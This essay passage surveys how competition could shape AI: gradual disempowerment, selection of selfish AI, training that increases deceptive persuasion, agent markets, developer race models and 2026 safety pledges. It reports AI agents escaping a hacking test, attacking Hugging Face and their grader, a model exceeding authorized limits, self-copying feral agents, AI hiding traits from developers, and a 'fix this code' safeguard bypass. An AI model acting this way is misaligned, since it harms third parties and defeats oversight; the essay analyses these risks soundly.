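Power maximizers that lasted would at least need a deep knowledge of the universe and the ability to solve new problems. Cancer grows fast, but it can't develop technology, and it dies when it kills its host. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, a world of power maximizers would be full of conscious beings. If consciousness depends on a special feature of animal brains, selection might remove it as soon as it became even a slight disadvantage. Nobody knows which is true, and even if these beings were conscious, they could be miserable.

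Cooperation has better prospects, because agents can do things together that none could do alone. But agents have the most reason to cooperate with partners who can repay a favour or punish a betrayal. Competition could reward loyalty among the strong and still leave the weak with nothing, like coffee pickers whom the owner no longer needs.

Some philosophers hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and want to bring it about. Carlsmith replies in the Forethought interview that selection could still weaken the desire to act on that knowledge. Intelligent minds get mathematics right partly because correct mathematics is useful. If mistakes in one branch made people more powerful, enough selection might produce minds that were wrong about that branch despite being brilliant at everything else. Moral knowledge would be at risk in the same way if acting on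 it made people less powerful.

Much also depends on whether defence beats attack. Whoever settles a star first might need few resources to defend it, because an attacker would have to send weapons across light years. A slower civilization could then keep what it had and live as it liked. But the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge, making them easy to hit. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins at about 80 per cent, but that was a judgement about technology nobody has built. If attack wins, the slower side has to keep up with its rivals' weapons, and a rival that likes building weapons won't agree to stop.

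Competitiveness may also depend on the environment and the opponent, rather than being a single scale. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, and that A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Male side-blotched lizards in California show a similar cycle. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Whichever type becomes common gives an opening to the type that beats it, so none takes over permanently.

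The growth table excludes such loops because it gives each group a single fixed rate. If real competition has loops, a civilization with good values might always do well in some place or period. But loops protect only the types in them. For example, all three kinds of lizard could lose a trait that helps none of them, and the cycle would continue.

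## What changes when AI agents do the competing

Competition could turn against people long before any power maximizer appears. Markets have mostly served people because of one of Alexander's four brakes: firms need customers and workers, and politicians need voters. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and payments for labour are about 60 per cent. (People earn most of what they spend, so the two figures overlap.)

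*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence keeps economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want, and that it may matter more than deliberate efforts such as boycotts and elections. If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, the paper argues, firms and governments would need people less and less, and people would slowly lose their influence, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

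### How workers, buyers and voters could lose influence

Past machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Someone still has to decide which sums to do on a calculator. An AI system may be able to make that decision as well as do the sums, and then people may have no other work to move to. AI systems are also easy to copy, don't need sleep, and don't require employers to pay a minimum wage or social security contributions.

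Competition makes it hard for a firm to limit its use of AI. Imagine two shipping companies whose customers use AI to book cargo space. One lets its own AI accept bookings within a second, while the other has a manager approve each booking, which takes an hour. The manager catches a few bad deals, but by the time she has approved a good one, the customer has often gone elsewhere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), this pressure reinforces itself, because once AI has sped up business, firms need still more AI to keep up.

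Workers may do well at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines take over every task. By then few people may have the skills to take the work back, since hardly anyone will spend years training for a job that is about to disappear.

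Losing wages also weakens people as buyers. Suppose a country has 100 people, ten of whom own all the land and machines. It produces $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to wages, or $60,000 each, and $4 million to the ten owners. Then AI takes over all the work, output grows to $100 million, wages fall to zero and the owners receive everything. A 10 per cent tax, shared equally, would give each of the 100 people $100,000 a year, so even those who own nothing would be richer than before. But in the old economy, the 90 who own nothing could have almost stopped production by refusing to work. In the new one, a strike costs the owners nothing, so the 90 depend on the government to keep collecting the tax.

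Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people live well but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, just as the solder maker and the cannery outbid the toymaker for tin. Prices would still direct resources to the highest bidders, who would rarely be people.

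States have also needed people as skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues partly credit this need with bringing about public schools and wider voting rights. They point to rentier states, which can listen less to their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue and hardly tax the public. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft and even interpret the laws. Oil money doesn't always make a government less responsive. Norway has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

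Culture would lose a safeguard as well. In Hayek's account, a ruinous custom tended to disappear with the group that followed it, because it needed people to practise and teach it. If AI systems come to write and spread most stories and arguments, an ideology could outlast the people it harms.

People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this may only move the problem to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but one that pays for their food and housing has power over them. The AI companies would also have plenty of money to lobby the government.

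### Whether people could keep control as owners

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply posted online, argues that people would keep their economic power even if wages vanished. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. People would still hold economic power, though perhaps very few of them would, like the ten owners in the country of 100, who are richer than ever.

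The reply makes similar arguments about culture and the state. People with money would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy neighbours who seemed to be flourishing. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is about ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

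This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little comfort to the 90. Owners may also be less secure than they look. A worker who loses her savings to a thief can earn more. Someone who lives on dividends and has no useful skill can't, so she depends on a government that enforces her property rights and doesn't need her for anything. Nor does ownership always bring control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no real say over the rates or the spending. (The comparison is imperfect, because British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.)

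The author also asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and AI might manage their affairs better, depending on how fully it shares their aims. The author then tries to build a stronger version of the original argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, AI systems neither seek power nor fully serve their users. Companies gain an advantage by using them anyway, and many people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger.

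Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist, and he thinks the resulting conflicts could slow or redirect the spread of AI. People who expect the most advanced machines might even cause the largest upheaval before those machines arrive.

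Whether resistance succeeds will depend partly on when it comes. Dockworkers can close a port by striking, but only until machines load the ships. Workers have the most leverage while their wages are still good, when they have the least reason to use it. This counts against the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can deal with these problems as they emerge, with help from better AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a member of Kulveit's group lists leaving the problem to future AI among the common ways of avoiding it. But one commenter on the online post of *Gradual Disempowerment* reasonably asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, since it is hard to judge the danger without knowing how strong each of these pressures is.

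### Breeding AI and letting it go feral

Competition could also change the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many kinds, drop the unsuccessful ones and base new ones on the rest. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects selfish AI to spread. AI systems could also evolve much faster than any animal species, because computers copy programs quickly.

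The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet them too, but for generations people killed dogs that bit them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers also borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign whole products at once, while biological evolution mostly makes small changes within a line of descent.

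They add that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army might breed AI for its ability to kill, as people have bred some dogs to fight. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted. The farmers who bred from their best layers had full control over which hens had chicks, but they selected only for eggs and got aggressive hens. An AI company that keeps whichever version brings in the most revenue could make the same mistake.

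Boudry and Friederich also consider this kind of accident, comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power. They argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. The example of aviation suggests they are likely to be right when failures are easy to notice and punish. Everyone hears about a plane crash, passengers avoid the airline, and regulators can ground the aircraft. It is much harder to notice when a chatbot slightly distorts the truth to keep people talking.

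Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich use it for an AI that wants to go on existing regardless of what its designers want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses it for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. One of its examples is AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, which even a perfectly obedient AI could do. Developers might reject every system that resisted being switched off and still spread selfishness in this wider sense, because customers would pay for the results.

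A clever AI might also understand how its developers were selecting it and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to want to do so, which makes the argument circular. They are right that hiding a trait doesn't explain where it came from. But an AI could pick up a selfish habit because it helped the AI get selected, before the AI was clever enough to hide anything, just as the hens became bullies without planning to.

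Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", that is, AI that copies itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. Suppose an AI agent earns $120 a month online and pays $100 for the computer it runs on. If it sends the remaining $20 to its owner, there will still be only one agent after five years. If it saves the money, it can start a copy on a second computer after five months. If every copy does the same, there will be 4,096 agents after five years, provided they can all find paid work. An error in the agent's instructions about what to do with spare money would be enough to cause this, even if the agent has no goal of multiplying.

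### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when people control the selection but reward only popularity. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, takes its title from Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

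For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the two versions and chose one. In the simpler form of training, the model learned to imitate the winning versions; in the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete on new material against the same model without this training, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

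They report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The sales were simulated, and the 6.3 per cent increase means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56.3 per cent of the time instead of half the time. The sales and election figures also each combine results from different training runs, which the table keeps separate.

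| Task | Model | What it learned from | Gain over an even split | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
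| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In the most striking run, Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 in every 1,000 to 48. But when Llama went through the same training, its false posts fell from 78 in every 1,000 to 55. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won almost no extra customers. El and Zou checked for five kinds of harm, and on average each kind increased for both models, except for Llama's false posts.

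The models mostly won without lying. After training with comments, 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won and would otherwise have had an even chance, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained. The rest came from pitches in which GPT-4o found nothing false. A company could probably remove the false claims and keep most of its advantage, which should encourage anyone who, like Hayek, relies on general laws against fraud. But false claims increased even though the models were told to be truthful, and a company that no one is likely to sue has little reason to do more than give that instruction.

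Simulated customers can't return a phone case after learning that it isn't silicone, or warn their friends about the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims, which might reduce the harm. When they showed real people pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so its skill at persuasion carried over to humans. But the test didn't measure whether people would still favour a seller after catching it in a lie.

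El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 18 per cent on average, as did populist campaign statements, by 19 per cent. Disinformation in the elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. This second test supports some of the results, but it is not an independent replication, because the same researchers ran it on the same two models. Their error estimates come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone trained the models again.

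### AI agents on both sides of a market

Sellers may soon have to persuade AI agents instead of people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, studies this in a simulated market. Some agents shop for customers, and others represent invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays. The agents face a small version of Hayek's problem, because the customer's agent starts without information about who can meet the request or at what price, and a restaurant's agent doesn't have the customer's budget.

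Some of the results support Hayek. When agents received ideal search results, the best models achieved close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. Agents might also uncover knowledge that prices and websites leave out. A business may offer many combinations that it never lists, and few shoppers will telephone to ask about them, but an agent can ask with almost no effort.

However, performance fell sharply as the market grew, and every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose a customer wants empanadas and free parking. One restaurant's agent answers within a second and offers a meal worth $5 more to her than it costs. Another takes three seconds and offers one worth $8 more. If her agent accepts the first offer, she is $3 worse off, and restaurants have a reason to buy faster computers instead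 of better ingredients. Since a fast reply helps a restaurant only if it beats its rivals' replies, restaurants could end up in an arms race over speed that doesn't improve the food.

A company could compete by selling a shopping agent that waits for several offers, and customers who noticed the difference would switch to it. But many might not notice, because a customer who got the $5 benefit never hears about the $8 one. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't see how their agent was designed, whether it found the best offer, or whether it has a reason to promote sponsored products.

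Earlier simulations also had mixed results. El and Zou cite work in which models developed cooperation and social norms over repeated interactions, similar to how Ostrom's participants did when they could talk. Bansal and colleagues cite studies that found collusion between pairs of agents. The same ability may explain both results, because agents that can keep an agreement to clean a lake can also keep one to raise the price of fish.

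### Who would enforce the rules

Any market needs a way to hold traders to their promises, and AI agents make this harder. A dishonest shopkeeper can't easily change identity, but an agent with a bad reputation can start again under a new name or run as a thousand copies. A market for agents would therefore need to register each one and link it to someone who can pay for the harm it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company for AI agents, called an A-corp, to identify them and hold them liable. An A-corp could build up its own resources, which victims could claim as compensation.

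The market could also require a deposit. If an agent can gain $100 by cheating and gets caught one time in ten, a $500 deposit won't deter it, because it loses only $50 per attempt on average. The deposit has to be more than $1,000. Ratings from past customers would be a cheaper safeguard, but a seller could create hundreds of agents to praise it unless the register prevented this. Somebody would also have to hold the deposits, investigate complaints and decide who had cheated.

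Limits on trade could deal with other problems. The market might collect offers for ten seconds before any agent could accept one, so that restaurants gained nothing by replying in one second instead of three. It might also cap how much an agent could spend in a day, or forbid agents to rent computers to run copies of themselves. Under that ban, the agent that saved its spare $20 a month would remain a single agent as long as every company that rents out computers obeyed.

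In Bansal and colleagues' market, a central server handles search, messages and payments, so whoever runs it could impose such limits immediately. In a real market, the operator would probably be a profit-seeking company, which might prefer to charge sellers for first place in the queue. Companies that supply AI models already set some rules. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. But a company can drop such a rule at any time, and a campaign that is refused can train an open model instead, as El and Zou did.

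Personal agents might settle some harms without a detailed rule for each. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents that search and negotiate for people to dramatically reduce the cost of making deals. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could bargain over externalities if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear. The coffee grower saves 20 cents a pound by dumping waste that costs the fishers 50 cents. If the fishers have a right to clean water, she would have to pay them at least 50 cents to keep dumping, so she stops. If she has a right to dump, they can pay her 30 cents to stop, and both sides gain. Hundreds of fishers would find this hard to arrange, but their agents might do it in seconds.

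The river ends up clean in both cases, but the law determines who pays, and a court has to enforce the deal. If growers have the right to dump, some may threaten to do it to collect payment. Faster bargaining also doesn't stop an owner like Mike from refusing to sign until the others pay him. A large company can afford a more capable agent than a fisher can, and the rare bird on the plantation has no money, so somebody would have to pay for an agent to bargain for it.

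Each of these designs still needs a government, at least in the background. *How to Count AIs* responds to the objection that rich A-corps could speed up gradual disempowerment partly by suggesting that governments could tax them heavily, since AI may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxes rise. It also relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect this power to weaken once governments no longer need their citizens' work or taxes. People would therefore do better to set up the register, the deposits and the taxes while governments still depend on them. Even then, a government can enforce these rules only within its jurisdiction. If one country requires a $1,000 deposit and its neighbour requires none, owners can register their agents next door, and the first country must either shut those agents out of its market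 or lower its deposit.

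## Rivalry between AI developers and the case for dispersed power

Companies that build AI can undercut each other on safety, much as countries can when they register AI agents. A company that tests a new model for three extra months gives its rivals three more months to release theirs first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much such a race would reduce safety if the first team to build a very powerful AI received the entire reward.

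### When caution costs speed

In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and another team's success as 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a number *μ*. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that taking fewer precautions gains them little.

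If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1 both choose total safety, and neither knows how capable either of them is, each wins half the time and there is no risk of disaster. If one team then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth almost 1 to it, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. It also runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts about 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut its own safety.

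The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. Another small cut would still add a percentage point to a team's chance of winning, but a win is now worth only 0.5, so the gain just offsets the added risk. The race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. With *n* teams, safety settles at *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 1.

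| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, *e*. Close races between enemies are therefore the most dangerous. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of only 0.3, but with half the enmity it chooses 0.6.

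Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 6, the risk is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are seldom all weak at once.

The finding about information weakens the case for having AI companies let in inspectors who publish what they see. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement.

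The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. One reader replied to Armstrong and colleagues on the forum LessWrong that developers will need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. If repairing an unreliable product takes away half the speed a team gains by skipping precautions, safety in the case of two ignorant enemies doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the risk disappears.

A disaster in the model is also never worse than losing to a bitter rival. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarizes a newer two-player model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that drops this assumption. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Suppose a laggard values overtaking the leader at 10, and sprinting gives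 it an even chance of doing so but a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It will sprint only if it rates the harm from a disaster below 50. The laggard in the Leuven model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a disaster, but not when its computer chips are cut off. A larger prize for the winner leaves less room for agreement, and Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes the largest prize possible.

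### Pledges that bent in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to adopting the leader's rule from the race model as policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

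Many of the people who build AI say that no company can slow down by itself. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the statement, they blamed "intense competitive pressure" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

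The letter followed an incident in July that alarmed the industry, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown. He warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom", and that AI was advancing much faster because it now helped to build its successors. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had then. But he argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

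Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

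Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right". But the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman told his staff he was worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, a story Devor repeats in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry as a whole needn't slow down, and cited a delay at Meta as an example of what one company could do.

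On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to verify the results, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an article critical of the companies, notes that they already did most of this. The accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines or penalties. Its terms are weaker than what any signer had publicly demanded that month.

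Even the promise about evaluators was scaled back somewhat. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. The race also continued, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all releasing new models in November.

### Pauses that nobody forced

Competition does not decide everything, however, since several companies stopped unilaterally. OpenAI paused model training after the attack on Hugging Face. It also slowed its wider development work and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's legal guide *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September it shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably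 kept to what OpenAI had authorized it to do.

Anthropic went further on 30 November by postponing the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision. He called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over the nearest rival. Amodei promised a longer delay if the company was still not satisfied in January, but repeated that he considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

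Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work. In the race model, a team that does this falls behind. A real developer could keep up if safer models attracted enough customers, staff or money to make up for the lost time.

Amodei describes how hiring could spread safety practices among AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls the result a race to the top. Zvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would give other companies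 a false impression of how much it matters. Staff can also leave. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that companies were racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, left around the same time to evaluate AI from outside the company.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Little can be inferred about the cause from a single day's price, but the rise counts against the idea that a company must lose its investors if it waits six weeks.

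These events fit more than one explanation. OpenAI had obvious reasons to stop after its agents attacked another company, since a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. A model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so shelving it may have cost less than it seems. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the suspicion that Amodei's September essay was marketing for the coming share sale. The government also made some of the decisions. In June the White House used export controls to shut down two new Claude models, and a company that expects more such interventions may hold a model back before officials do.

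Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without this pressure, or how much faster they would have moved without safety concerns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic could therefore delay one stage of training by six weeks and still move faster over the year than before. The most telling case would be a company that held back a profitable model because of a danger outsiders couldn't see, while a rival was about to overtake it. Anthropic's delay comes closest, but the explanation for it comes mainly from Anthropic.

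Better measurements could settle part of this. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and has proposed using it to track the pace of progress. If every company published the same measure, a slowdown would be easier to see. But outsiders would have to rely on companies to report it honestly, because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions.

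### Why many developers may be safer than one

Hayek argued that competition helps people discover what works, and his argument can be applied to AI safety research. Nobody yet knows the best way to make a powerful AI safe. If five companies try different methods, four can copy the one that works, while a single developer might spend years on a method that doesn't.

Rivals can also check each other. A company gains when it finds a fault in a competitor's model, and its engineers know where to look. When the White House shut down the two Claude models, users could turn to other companies' systems. If there had been only one developer, the same order would have cut off everyone. Anyone who took control of that developer by buying it, hacking it or winning an election would also control the most advanced AI.

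Having more developers with varied methods makes people safer only if good AI systems can stop or contain bad ones. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to make its AI safe. If one safe AI is enough to protect everybody, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if one unsafe AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer fails is about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single developer. If all five use similar methods, their failures will tend to happen together, and both numbers move towards 10 per cent.

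Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make this condition true. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", a variation on the slogan of people who want to accelerate all technology. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, especially those that anyone can use without a central authority. His examples include better ventilation and air filters against epidemics, software mathematically proven to be correct, and tools that let users with opposing views add corrections to misleading posts.

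Buterin argues that defence also protects freedom. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped its small self-governing communities survive without a powerful ruler to protect them. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector and have to hope that it treats them well. In several Twitter polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it, and a majority chose the delay in every poll. His followers don't represent the general public, but the result suggests that supporters of new technology may fear a monopoly more than a delay.

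Buterin doesn't expect defence to be enough in every case. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new authorization each week. This control would be central, but it would give the signers much less power to choose winners, because one authorization would work for every chip and they couldn't switch off only a rival's machines.

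The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, makes an economic case for competition in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. Any company with servers can offer such a model to customers, so its price falls towards the cost of the computing. Users can also adapt it to needs its developer never thought of. The institute complains that the best-known open models now come from China, are subject to Beijing's content rules and have safety limits that are easier to bypass. It wants American companies to release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them for danger.

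The July debate over open models shows the limits of this agreement. Many companies signed a letter supporting them, but Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic did not. Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

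### When attack is cheaper than defence

Because an attacker can break into software through a single flaw, defenders have to check for all of them. AI makes these flaws much easier to find. Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model had found flaws in widely used programs that people had missed for almost twenty years.

It is also hard to give defenders a tool that attackers can't use. The White House shut down the two Claude models after learning of a way around the safeguards of one, Fable 5. According to Zvi in *AI #173*, the trick was to ask the model to "fix this code". Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would repair a program, and anyone could work out the weakness from the repair. Zvi argues that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at writing secure software.

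The same skill does help defenders. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If attackers get a similar tool a year later, they will find few of those problems left. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws that a new model can detect, and it can repair 50 a day. If it gets the model a month before attackers do, it can repair them all in time, but if both get it on the same morning, attackers still have 950 flaws to choose from the next day. The order in which people gain access may therefore matter more than whether attack or defence is easier in general.

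This gives developers a reason to let software companies and hospitals use a powerful model before the public does, and a reason not to release the newest models with open weights immediately. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and small firms may wait longest. Repairs can also do damage. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that some computer systems crashed in November because their owners had to patch them so quickly.

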